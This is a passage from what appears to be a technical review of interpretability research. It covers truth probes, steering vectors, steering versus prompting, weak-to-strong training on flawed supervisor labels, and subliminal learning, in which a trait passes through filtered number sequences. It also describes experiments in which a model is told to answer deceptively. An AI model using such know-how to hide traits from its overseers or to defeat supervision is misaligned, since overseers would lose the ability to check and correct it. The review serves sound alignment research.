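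Wu and colleagues also used a method called ReFT-r1 to train a single vector both to detect a concept and to make the model more likely to write text that expresses it. ReFT-r1 was competitive on both tests, and was the only method for editing hidden states that came close to prompting and fine-tuning at steering. One direction can therefore detect and steer fairly well, even if separate directions would do each a little better. However, it is much easier to check that steering made a model mention a bridge than that it changed what the model represents as true.

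### Whether the model uses a truth probe's direction

A probe direction could also be irrelevant to the model's behaviour, in which case removing it should change nothing. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with $t_G$, the general truth direction from the earlier account of negation, at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer deceptively and recorded whether it called each statement true or false. Removing $t_G$ from the hidden state changed 18.1% of the answers.

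Removing 16 random features from a sparse autoencoder changed only 0.7%. This is a weak control because most features are inactive on any given statement, so removing them may barely change the hidden state. A random direction with a similar amount of activity would have been a better control.

Other results make it less likely that the disturbance alone explains the changed answers. The 16 features best aligned with $t_G$ accounted for 13.9% of the hidden state's length, but removing them changed only 6% to 7% of answers. Removing another 16 features, which ranked highly for both alignment and estimated influence on the answer, changed 12% of answers, although they accounted for only 5.7% of the length. Tiwari and colleagues point out that alignment does not measure how active a feature is. A closely aligned feature can still contribute little if it is rarely active.

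In a test on 800 statements, removing the influential features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Most of the changes were therefore on true statements, as expected if the features helped the model identify true statements. But the model might also have been less confident in those answers to begin with, which would have made them easier to change to "false".

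This result is consistent with the steering experiments. Researchers compute $t_G$ from average hidden states without correcting for noise, so it is more like a mean difference than the best probe. The experiments show that a truth direction can affect behaviour, at least in one layer of one model, but not that every accurate truth probe would.

### Recognising a problem and acting on it

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction that both detects and steers a behavior. When asked for JSON data, Gemma-2-2B always wrapped it in code-block markers. The researchers subtracted the model's output vector for those markers from its vector for an opening brace. Reading hidden states along the resulting direction showed whether the model was about to use the markers, and adding the direction eliminated them on all 32 test questions. None of 100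 random directions had this effect.

The result was different for made-up places and people. A probe perfectly separated questions about them from questions about real ones, but the direction that detected made-up names was 83 degrees from the direction for refusing to answer. Steering with the mean difference between made-up and real names made the model invent *more* answers.

Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that the angle is hard to interpret. A format direction computed from average hidden states was also nearly perpendicular to the one that worked. Recognising a made-up name is also a different concept from refusing to answer, since a model could recognise that a name is made up and still write a story about it.

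Sadeghi and Becker had more success with a direction for "unknown". They compared questions for which none of the model's six answers was right with questions for which at least one was. Steering towards "unknown" made the model decline to answer 18% to 44% of the questions it had answered wrongly and inconsistently, compared with 1% to 9% for a random direction. Steering this way had little effect on confident errors. In Qwen and Gemma, the best probe for "unknown" steered about as well as the mean difference.

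The choice of classes probably explains why this mean difference worked and the one for made-up names didn't. The model had declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions in the "unknown" class, so the mean difference included declining, the behaviour the researchers wanted to produce. In Galeone and colleagues' data, the classes differed in whether the name was real, and the model usually invented an answer about a made-up name instead of declining.

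Correcting an error by steering is harder still. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models with up to 7 billion parameters along directions that separated right from wrong answers, and corrected no errors. Their probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and they steered at only one layer and one token. Even an accurate direction for "this answer is wrong" doesn't necessarily contain the right answer, so a failure to correct errors is not evidence that the probe found a different concept.

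### Different vectors with the same effect

The opposite problem occurs when several steering vectors have the same effect, because the effect then can't show which of them represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof that this can happen. For small pushes, the model's output scores $o$ change in proportion to the steering vector:

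$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

The matrix $J$ records how much each output score responds to each entry of the hidden state. Suppose some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ produce the same output. So does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. The set of all vectors with no effect is called the null space of $J$.

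For example, suppose the output depends only on the first two of three numbers. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) then have the same effect on the output, although they are 66 degrees apart. A probe that reads the third number would respond to only the second vector. Two steering vectors can therefore produce the same output but affect a probe differently.

The algebra is correct, but how much it matters depends on the size of the null space. A model has many more output scores than entries in its hidden state, so the null space may contain only zero. For the result to matter, the null space also has to be nearly the same for every prompt, because $J$ changes with the prompt.

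Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space covers 94% of dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and about 87% in Qwen2.5-3B. But they measured where hidden states vary across 200 prompts, not which changes affect the output. Two hundred hidden states can't vary along more than 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have shown no variation, regardless of their effect on the output. And a dimension that rarely varies could still have a large effect when pushed. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether their estimate matches the null space of $J$.

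The main experiment compared steering with a mean difference $v$ to steering with $v$ plus a random vector perpendicular to it, for five traits including formality, sentiment and truthfulness. Classifiers scored the resulting text. The scores for the two methods differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

This doesn't show that the two vectors steer equally well. Suppose a formality score is 0.30 without steering, 0.60 with $v$, and 0.59 with $v$ plus the random vector. Both vectors would then be about equally effective. If the scores were 0.30, 0.31 and 0.31, neither vector would have much effect, but the difference between them would also be small. We can't tell these cases apart from the reported effect sizes, because none compares steering with no steering. The random vectors also had a length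 of 1, and the paper doesn't describe scaling $v$ to match. If $v$ was much longer, adding the random vector would barely have changed its direction.

A second experiment compared the mean difference with a direction from principal component analysis. The two were often far apart, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but the text scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations for every trait and model. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Unless the researchers chose the sign, a component that controlled a trait would push it the wrong way about half the time, and some differences should have been large. The small differences in all ten comparisons fit better with weak steering than with equivalence.

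Their measurements of the output scores do include a run without steering, and they count against the null-space explanation. A vector in the null space wouldn't move the scores at all. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering with $v$ moved them by a distance of 113, and adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 118. Across all traits and both models, the random vector moved the scores 54% to 105% as far as $v$ had.

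Venkatesh and Kurapath stress a different comparison: adding the random vector to $v$ changed the output less than replacing $v$ with a random vector. Simple geometry predicts this difference. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as $v$ moves the hidden state by that length, while replacing $v$ with an unrelated vector moves it about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far. If the output responded equally to all directions, the ratio of the first output change to the second would be about 0.71. In Qwen, it was between 0.67 and 0.73. In Llama, it was lower, as one would expect if $v$ affects the output more than a random vector does.

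So the experiments mainly suggest that a random addition doesn't push a trait consistently up or down, even though it changes the output considerably. The proof still shows that a steering vector can't be identified from its effects alone if the null space is large. But the vectors that can't be distinguished differ only by a component that has no effect, so two steering vectors can still be compared by the changes they cause, $Jv$, rather than by the angle between them.

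## Whether steering and prompting produce the same internal state

A prompt and a steering vector can both change a model's answer from "no" to "yes", but they may or may not do so through the same internal change. For example, a steering vector that makes a model call a statement true might cause the model to represent the statement as true, or it might only make the model more likely to output the word "true".

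### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats both methods as ways of changing a belief. A belief here is the probability $p$ that the model gives to a concept $c$, such as a persona to answer as, rather than to its opposite $c'$. The formulas are simplest in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero at 50% and negative below that. For a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives

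$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, which is how strongly the model favours the concept before any examples. The second is the evidence, which would grow in proportion to $N$ if all $N$ examples of a persona's answers counted equally. Earlier studies found that later examples count for less, so the term uses $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead.

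For steering, they assume that the model reads the concept along a direction $d$. Adding $m$ times $d$ to the hidden state then raises the log-odds by an amount proportional to $m$, whatever the prompt contains. This has the same effect as changing the prior. The full formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the log-odds without steering or examples, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how quickly evidence builds up.

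If a model starts with a belief of 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds, a steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the belief to about 28%. The same vector would raise a belief of 50% to 88%, but a belief of 0.1% only to 0.7%. A vector can therefore seem to have little effect with one prompt and a large effect with another, even though it shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

Examples could have the same effect as the vector. If $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.5, 16 examples also add 2, because $0.5 \times \sqrt{16} = 2$. Bringing the belief above 50% would take 35 examples without steering and four with it.

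### The persona experiments

The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 similar exchanges in which the assistant answered as the persona would. They also steered one layer with a mean-difference vector at various strengths, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts for each number of exchanges.

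The formula's four constants were fitted separately for each persona, leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time. Its predictions for the left-out strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual results. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona's answer to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. That correlation was 0.91 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B.

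The 0.98 figure is less impressive than it looks because models adopted these personas after fairly few examples, so many of the averages were close to 1. The formula also did well at predicting the crossover point, which is a harder test.

But it works only for moderate steering. The expected curve held for steering up to about 3 times the mean difference for the first three personas and 1.5 times for the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer moved back towards 50%, even after many examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that large pushes can produce hidden states unlike any that later layers received in training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which builds on the belief formula, also treats the effects as additive only within a limited range.

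Personality traits are a favourable case for steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B, steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). One steering direction may be enough to make a model more narcissistic, but imitating a particular person requires a lot of specific knowledge.

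### Adding up without a shared belief

The persona experiments define "belief" as the probability of the persona's answer. The results therefore show that examples and steering have additive effects on the log-odds of an answer, but not that both change the same quantity inside the model. The same formula would fit if examples and steering worked through separate sets of components that each added to the score of the persona's answer.

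*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified model without assuming any belief. In that model, steering with strength $\alpha$ multiplies the probability of each word $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The term $M(z)$ measures how strongly the contrast between the two sets of training prompts favours that word. Changes in log-odds are again proportional to steering strength, because of how models turn scores into probabilities.

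The persona data rule out a vector that only favours the word "yes". Adding the vector made the persona's answers more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the rest, so a vector that only favoured "yes" should have about the same average effect whether the researchers added or subtracted it. The vector's effect must therefore depend on the statement.

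In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for an internal belief. They stopped Llama-3.1-8B after each sentence of a story and asked how happy, sad or angry the story was. Linear probes predicted these ratings from hidden states recorded while the model read only the story, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, which suggests that steering changed something that several answers depend on. But to test whether steering and prompting produce the same state, researchers would also have to compare the steered hidden states with those from a sadder story.

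### Changing a state instead of an answer

Suppose a model is adding numbers and has a running total of 12. An edit that makes it output 19 might have changed the total to 15 just before the model added 4, or it might have pushed the model directly towards "19". To find out which, a researcher can change the 4 to a 5. If the edit changed the total, the model should now output 20.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) based a test on this idea in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down which of eight possible states it was in after each one. Each state had a visible part, which depended only on which moves had occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depended on their order. The model wrote down both, so the bit was "hidden" only in the sense that counting the moves isn't enough to work it out.

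One version of the task used the quaternions, a number system in which $ij = k$ but $ji = -k$. The hidden bit acts like the sign. A move that multiplies the current state on the left by $i$ takes $k$ to $-j$ and $-k$ to $j$. The other version used the symmetries of a square, where order also matters.

The researchers edited the hidden state at the token where the model had just written the current bit, leaving the written text unchanged. They added the mean difference between hidden states for the two values of the bit, restricted to 16 dimensions. The model's next bit matched the altered state in 80% of cases for the quaternions and 91% for the square. The same kind of edit in 16 random dimensions produced a match in about 2% of cases. In a second model, Mistral-7B, the match rates were 93% for the quaternions and 94% for the square.

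Two controls tested whether the edit had supplied an answer instead of a state:

- **Changing the next move:** The researchers kept the altered state and swapped the upcoming move for one that required a different bit. The model gave the bit required by the actual move more often than the other bit, by 57 percentage points for the quaternions and 68 for the square. A push towards a fixed answer would give a difference of zero.
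- **Copying a state with a different future:** They copied in the hidden state from a run that really was in the altered state but was about to produce the opposite bit. The model followed the current move, not the copied run, in 80% and 90% of cases.

The edit also affected later steps when the model wrote its own sequence of states. Its final answer followed the altered state in 72% of quaternion runs and 85% of square runs, counting only runs that were correct up to the edit.

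This is strong evidence that the edit changed a state, but the researchers had trained the model to write and use that state. In versions without this training, the edit didn't make the model compute from the altered value. A probe could still read the current bit from the same token with 100% accuracy, because the token was the bit. The experiment shows what a successful state edit looks like, but ordinary models may not store truth or a supervisor's opinion in a form that can be edited this way.

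### Function vectors and the states that prompts produce

Shih and colleagues then steered the quaternion model with function vectors, which are sums of average attention-head outputs. The vectors produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But the two changes had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and most of the function vector lay outside the 16 dimensions that the direct edit used.

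The researchers conclude that the function vector doesn't directly write the state. But the function vector was 2.2 times as long as the direct edit, so its component along that edit was about $0.25 \times 2.2$, or 55%, of the edit's length. That is just over halfway from one value of the bit to the other, which might be enough to change it in many cases. The function vector could therefore have worked partly by changing the same state, even though it also had a large component in other directions. Steering with the function vector after removing the shared component would test this.

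Ordinary language tasks have no known rule for updating a state, so Shih and colleagues tested a weaker prediction. If a function vector recreates the state that a good prompt produces, then copying in that state should work, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the change that the prompt makes.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on changing verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English into Spanish. A good prompt contained ten correct examples, while a shuffled prompt paired the same words with the wrong answers. For each model, they started from 64 shuffled prompts, changed the last token's hidden state, and measured how much more likely the right answer became relative to a wrong one. They compared this gain with the gain from copying in the good prompt's hidden states at the edited layer and every later one.

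| Change to the last token's hidden state | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompt's states at all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Good prompt's state at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector for the other task, at full length | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, at full length | 18% | −32% |

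The effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, the translation vector also worked better than the past-tense vector, so the effect is hard to explain as a stronger representation of the task as changing the tense. Llama responded much more selectively.

These results show that the vectors didn't recreate the good prompt's state at the edited token and layer, but they are weaker evidence about what happened later. The attention heads that supplied the vectors were in later layers than the edit, so at the edited layer a good prompt may not yet have brought much information about the task to the last token. In that case, the change a good prompt makes at that layer would be small, and copying it would do little, even if prompting and steering led to similar states later. Shih and colleagues also left the earlier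 tokens unchanged, so the shuffled examples could still affect later layers.

In another experiment, the researchers added a function vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, its effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases tested, across four tasks and both models, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late. Much of it survived only from layers 22 to 24 in Qwen, which has 28 layers, and from layers 18 to 25 in Llama, which has 32. There was therefore no sign that the vector soon produced a task state that persisted without it.

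### How far apart the hidden states are

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) object to treating steering and examples as equivalent. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a steered hidden state almost surely doesn't match the state produced by any prompt. This is because a model can read only a finite number of prompts, which produce a finite number of points in a continuous space. A steered state is very unlikely to match one of those points exactly.

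But an exact match is too strict a test, because even two paraphrases of the same prompt would fail it. The proof builds on an earlier result that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. Mishra and colleagues also found that, as they added examples to a prompt, the model's answers became more like its steered answers while its hidden states moved further from the steered ones. Longer prompts change hidden states for many reasons, so a comparison with equally long but irrelevant text would help interpret this result.

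A better yardstick is the distance between the states that equivalent prompts produce. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how closely steering reproduced a prompt's effect:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\|\Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{steer}}\|}{\|\Delta_{\text{prompt}}\|}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change from the unsteered hidden state. An error of 0 means that steering has the same effect as the prompt, and an error of 1 means that it comes no closer to that effect than leaving the model unsteered. Ordinary steering of Llama-3.2-3B towards sycophancy at one layer produced an error above 1 at that layer, so the steered state was further from the prompted state than the unsteered state was. The error fell below 1 in later layers, where the steered state was somewhat closer to the prompted state than the unsteered state was.

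Ordinary steering applies the same change to every token, whereas the sycophancy prompt strongly affected some tokens and barely affected others. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a steering method that edits every layer and sets a separate strength for each token. From layer 10 onwards, the steered states were closer to the prompted states than the states from equivalent prompts were to one another. This is partly because the method was trained on several prompts and could approximate the average of their states, which is usually closer to each state than the states are to each other. Even so, steering trained for this purpose can reproduce a prompted state about as well as a paraphrase of the prompt can.

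Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, explain how a match is possible within a single attention head. A head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Suppose an existing token has weight $a_t$ and contributes $v_t$, and an added prompt token would have weight $a_p$ and contribute $v_p$. Steering the existing token can give the same output if it changes that token's weight and contribution to

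$$a_t + a_p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

The required vector depends on the prompt and on the token receiving the information, and the proof covers only one layer. In tests on a real model, the match generally got worse as the number of prompt or steered tokens increased.

Zhu and Zhu also found that steering only the last token of a prompt often had much of the effect of steering throughout the response. It could even change how a model formatted its final answer after reasoning. The steering might have created a lasting internal state, or it might have changed the first few words, which then guided the rest. A researcher could test these explanations by giving those first words to an unsteered model and seeing whether it continued in the same way.

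### Where the two accounts conflict

The results for function vectors don't contradict the belief formula as a description of behaviour. The formula predicts how often a model will give an answer as the number of examples and the steering strength change, and Shih and colleagues didn't vary the two together. The persona vectors also worked at much smaller sizes, up to about three times the mean difference, while the function vectors were 26 and 77 times the natural change at the edited layer. So the finding that effective steering is unnaturally large may not apply to personas.

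The accounts do conflict if "belief" means a single internal state that examples and steering both change. In the earlier case, 16 examples and a steering vector each raised a belief from 5% to 28%. If both produced the same state, the model should respond the same way to any later input, such as a question about the persona's plans or an example of someone rejecting the persona. The persona experiments end with one yes-or-no answer, so they don't test this. Additivity doesn't settle the question either, because the two effects would add up to the same total whether they combine in one internal state or only at the output. For function vectors, the evidence is against a shared state, but it's limited. The main comparison covers only one task in each of two models, chosen because steering worked well there, and the edits are made at only one layer and the last token.

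The same test could apply to truth. Suppose a researcher steers only the hidden states of the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the model then labels it true. If the model represents the statement as true, it should become more likely to answer "Sydney" when asked where Australia's parliament meets. If steering changed only the true-or-false answer, the model should still answer "Canberra". The premise experiment by Schouten and colleagues, described earlier, comes close to this test, because editing the premises also changed a probe's output on the answers that depended on them.

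## Fine-tuning on a supervisor's labels

A prompt or a steering vector affects a single run, but fine-tuning changes the weights and so affects every later question. If a supervisor's labels contain mistakes, training on them can teach the model to repeat those mistakes, or it can leave the model more accurate than the labels. The outcome depends mainly on how regular the mistakes are, how prominent the intended concept already is in the model, and how long training lasts.

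### What imperfect labels reward

Fine-tuning on true-or-false labels usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, written CE. This is the quantity that logistic regression maximises, with its sign reversed and the model's probability for "true" in place of the probe's. For statements the model can't tell apart, the loss is lowest when that probability equals the share the supervisor labelled true. If the supervisor mislabels a random 30% of statements, the best prediction is 0.7 for every true statement and 0.3 for every false one. A model that makes these predictions and picks the more likely answer is always right, even though only 70% of its training labels were correct.

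Now suppose the supervisor mislabels every long statement, and long statements make up 30% of the data. A model that represents both truth and length can fit every label by reversing its answer on the long ones. Its accuracy is then 70%, the same as the supervisor's.

Both results assume unlimited data and training. Truth alone fits 70% of the labels, so in a short run the model may learn truth but not the exception for long statements. This is more likely if truth is much more prominent than length in the hidden states.

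### The weak-to-strong experiments

OpenAI ran the best-known test of this in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and asked whether a much larger model could learn more from its labels than the small model knew. (Collin Burns had also led the work on CCS.)

For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of the data and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. A copy of the larger model trained on correct labels provided a ceiling. The main measure was the performance gap recovered:

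$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, each converted to a yes-or-no question, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer.

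Students also repeated some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a student that is always right will agree with it on exactly 70%. Actual agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so both models were wrong on some of the same questions. Not all of these shared errors have to be copied, because both models can get a hard question wrong independently.

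Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since a larger model has more capacity to imitate, and they suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting one another's errors. But on a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is correct, so larger students may have agreed less only because they were better at answering the questions.

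### Training a model to trust its own answers

The team's most successful remedy on the language tasks was a confidence loss, which rewards the student partly for agreeing with itself. Let $f$ be the student's probability, $f_w$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\left(f,\ (1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha \hat f\,\right)$$

where the second entry is the target. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. The cut-off for rounding is set so that half of each batch rounds to 1.

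Suppose the supervisor gives a true statement a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.6. Ordinary training would push the student down towards 0.3. If 0.6 rounds to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.75, the new target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so training pushes the student up instead.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovered share of the gap from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, the student matched the correct answers better than it matched the labels it was trained on.

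However, the formula strengthens whichever answer the student already leans towards, true or not. If the student had given the true statement 0.4, which rounds to 0, the target would have been 0.075. A student that leaned towards a popular misconception would become more confident in it. The method should therefore help when truth is more prominent than the supervisor's errors, but could do harm otherwise.

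### Regular and random mistakes

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake while keeping the error rate the same. They trained linear probes on hidden states for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only the first part of each hidden state, while the student could use all of it and so could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was only slightly more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became far more accurate than its labels.

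A third version added random mistakes to a supervisor's systematic ones. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the random mistakes. It had learned the systematic mistakes but not the random ones, as expected from the earlier example of misconceptions and slips.

In the most extreme test, the researchers made the supervisor's label trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt where the user gave that label as their own opinion and asked what the model thought. The average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The 4.6% figure has a margin of error of 10.8 points, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

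This test is closer than the main experiments to the case of a human supervisor. Before training, the students were not especially likely to represent a smaller model's errors. But human writing contains many misconceptions, and a model trained on it may represent them well. The OpenAI team gives this as one reason its main results could be too optimistic. Another is that the models' training text probably contained the answers to many of the tasks, or similar answers.

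### Stopping early and making the concept prominent

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen all of the training data once, because it learned the task before it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best moment would have raised the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task. But finding that moment required correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels gave only about a third of that improvement.

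Making the intended concept more prominent also helped. Before training the student on the preference labels, the researchers fine-tuned it to continue the same ChatGPT conversations, without using any information about which replies people preferred. This raised the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training.

Another experiment compared what linear probing and fine-tuning elicit on a subset of the language tasks. A linear probe trained with correct labels on the original model's last layer was right 72% of the time on average. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78% and clearly beat the fine-tuned model's own answers. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the hidden states, even as the model learned to repeat some of the labels' errors. Correct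 labels gave the probe an advantage over the fine-tuned model's answers, but they can't explain the rise from 72% to 78%, because both probes were trained with them.

### Mistakes that the student can't represent

Later theory mostly attributes the students' gains to their inability to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises earlier results in which a student beats its supervisor for this reason, and in which the gain grows with the misfit between them.

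A small example with squared error shows why. Put the truth at (0, 0) and the supervisor's labels at (3, 4), so the supervisor's squared error is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. Suppose the student can only reach points on the horizontal axis. The closest it can get to the labels is (3, 0), where its squared error is 9. Its squared distance from the labels is 16, which equals its improvement over the supervisor, $25 - 9$. A student that could also move vertically would reach (3, 4) and have the same error as the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for predicted probabilities. Under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. The paper also warns against training too long on weak labels.

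Other explanations rely on knowledge that the student already has. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a simplified model that a student can learn a task's easy features from its supervisor and supply the hard ones from its own pre-training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which repeats the OpenAI setup with 12 pairs of open models, also attributes the gain to the student and supervisor having complementary knowledge. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), most explanations rely on some advantage the student has over its supervisor, such as greater capacity, different regularization, or stopping training before it has learned the supervisor's errors.

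Any of these advantages could fail when the supervisor is a person who makes common human mistakes. A large language model can probably represent such mistakes, so the misfit could be small, and more capacity would then make them easier to copy. The theory doesn't imply that the student must copy them, since it might still learn the truth first and stop there. But a good result with a small model as supervisor is weak evidence that the same training would teach a student the truth when a person writes the labels.

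### Whether fine-tuning uses the directions that prompts reveal

If prompting and fine-tuning reach the same concept, training should change the hidden states in a way similar to a suitable prompt. Researchers often measure the prompt's effect with a persona vector, the mean difference in hidden states between prompts that call for a trait and prompts that call for its opposite.

These vectors are fairly stable when the prompts used to build them change. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses seven of them to monitor unwanted changes during training, each built from five prompts for a trait and five against it. Vectors rebuilt from random sets of three prompts on each side had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the originals, although the lowest was 0.68.

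Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared the two changes directly. They told a model in its system prompt to love a certain animal, then had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that referred to the animal, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these outputs. The copy often came to prefer the same animal, an effect known as subliminal learning. The researchers then computed two vectors from average hidden states:

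$$v_{\text{prompt}} = \bar h_{\text{original}}^{\,\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{original}}^{\,\text{neutral}} \qquad v_{\text{train}} = \bar h_{\text{tuned}}^{\,\text{neutral}} - \bar h_{\text{original}}^{\,\text{neutral}}$$

The cosine between the effect of the trait prompt on the original model and the effect of training when the prompt is neutral rose steadily during training. But it stayed at about 0.1 for copies trained on numbers from a neutrally prompted model.

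Adding $v_{\text{train}}$ to the original model made it express the preference without any fine-tuning. Resetting the tuned model's hidden states to their original values along that one direction removed more than half of the preference. The prompt's vector also predicted which traits would transfer. In tests with 16 animals, if the vector couldn't make the original model prefer an animal, training generally didn't transfer that preference.

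This is good evidence that training can install much the same direction that a prompt reveals. But the training data came from the prompted model, so it already contained the prompt's effect, which a human supervisor's labels would not. The effect also appeared only with low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change. The more usual Adam optimizer installed the vector, but plain gradient descent did not.

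Two other comparisons found a looser relationship. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared two vectors by adding each to the base model and measuring how often the model followed a misleading cue. One vector was the average change that chat training made to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, and the other was the change made by putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the prompt. The training vector raised the rate from 0.18 to 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the layer, and the dialogue vector raised it to 0.53 or 0.62. A random vector had no effect. Training and prompting therefore both made the model more likely to follow cues, though to different degrees, but this doesn't establish that they made the same internal change.

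The gap was much larger in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), which used the 500 concepts of AxBench. The researchers put four examples of a concept in a prompt, averaged the resulting change in the last token's hidden state, and added that average back at every layer. This prompt-derived vector scored 0.166 out of 2 for steering, compared with 0.867 for trained vectors added in the same way and 0.914 for low-rank fine-tuning. Text steered with the prompt-derived vector was relevant and reasonably fluent but rarely expressed the concept.

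A trained vector can therefore do something that the average effect of a few examples cannot. The comparison favours training, because the trained vectors were optimised to produce the concept, while the prompt's vector was only an average. The prompt's effect may also vary too much between inputs for an average to capture. A preference for owls is perhaps an unusually good case, since adding one fixed vector is enough to produce it.

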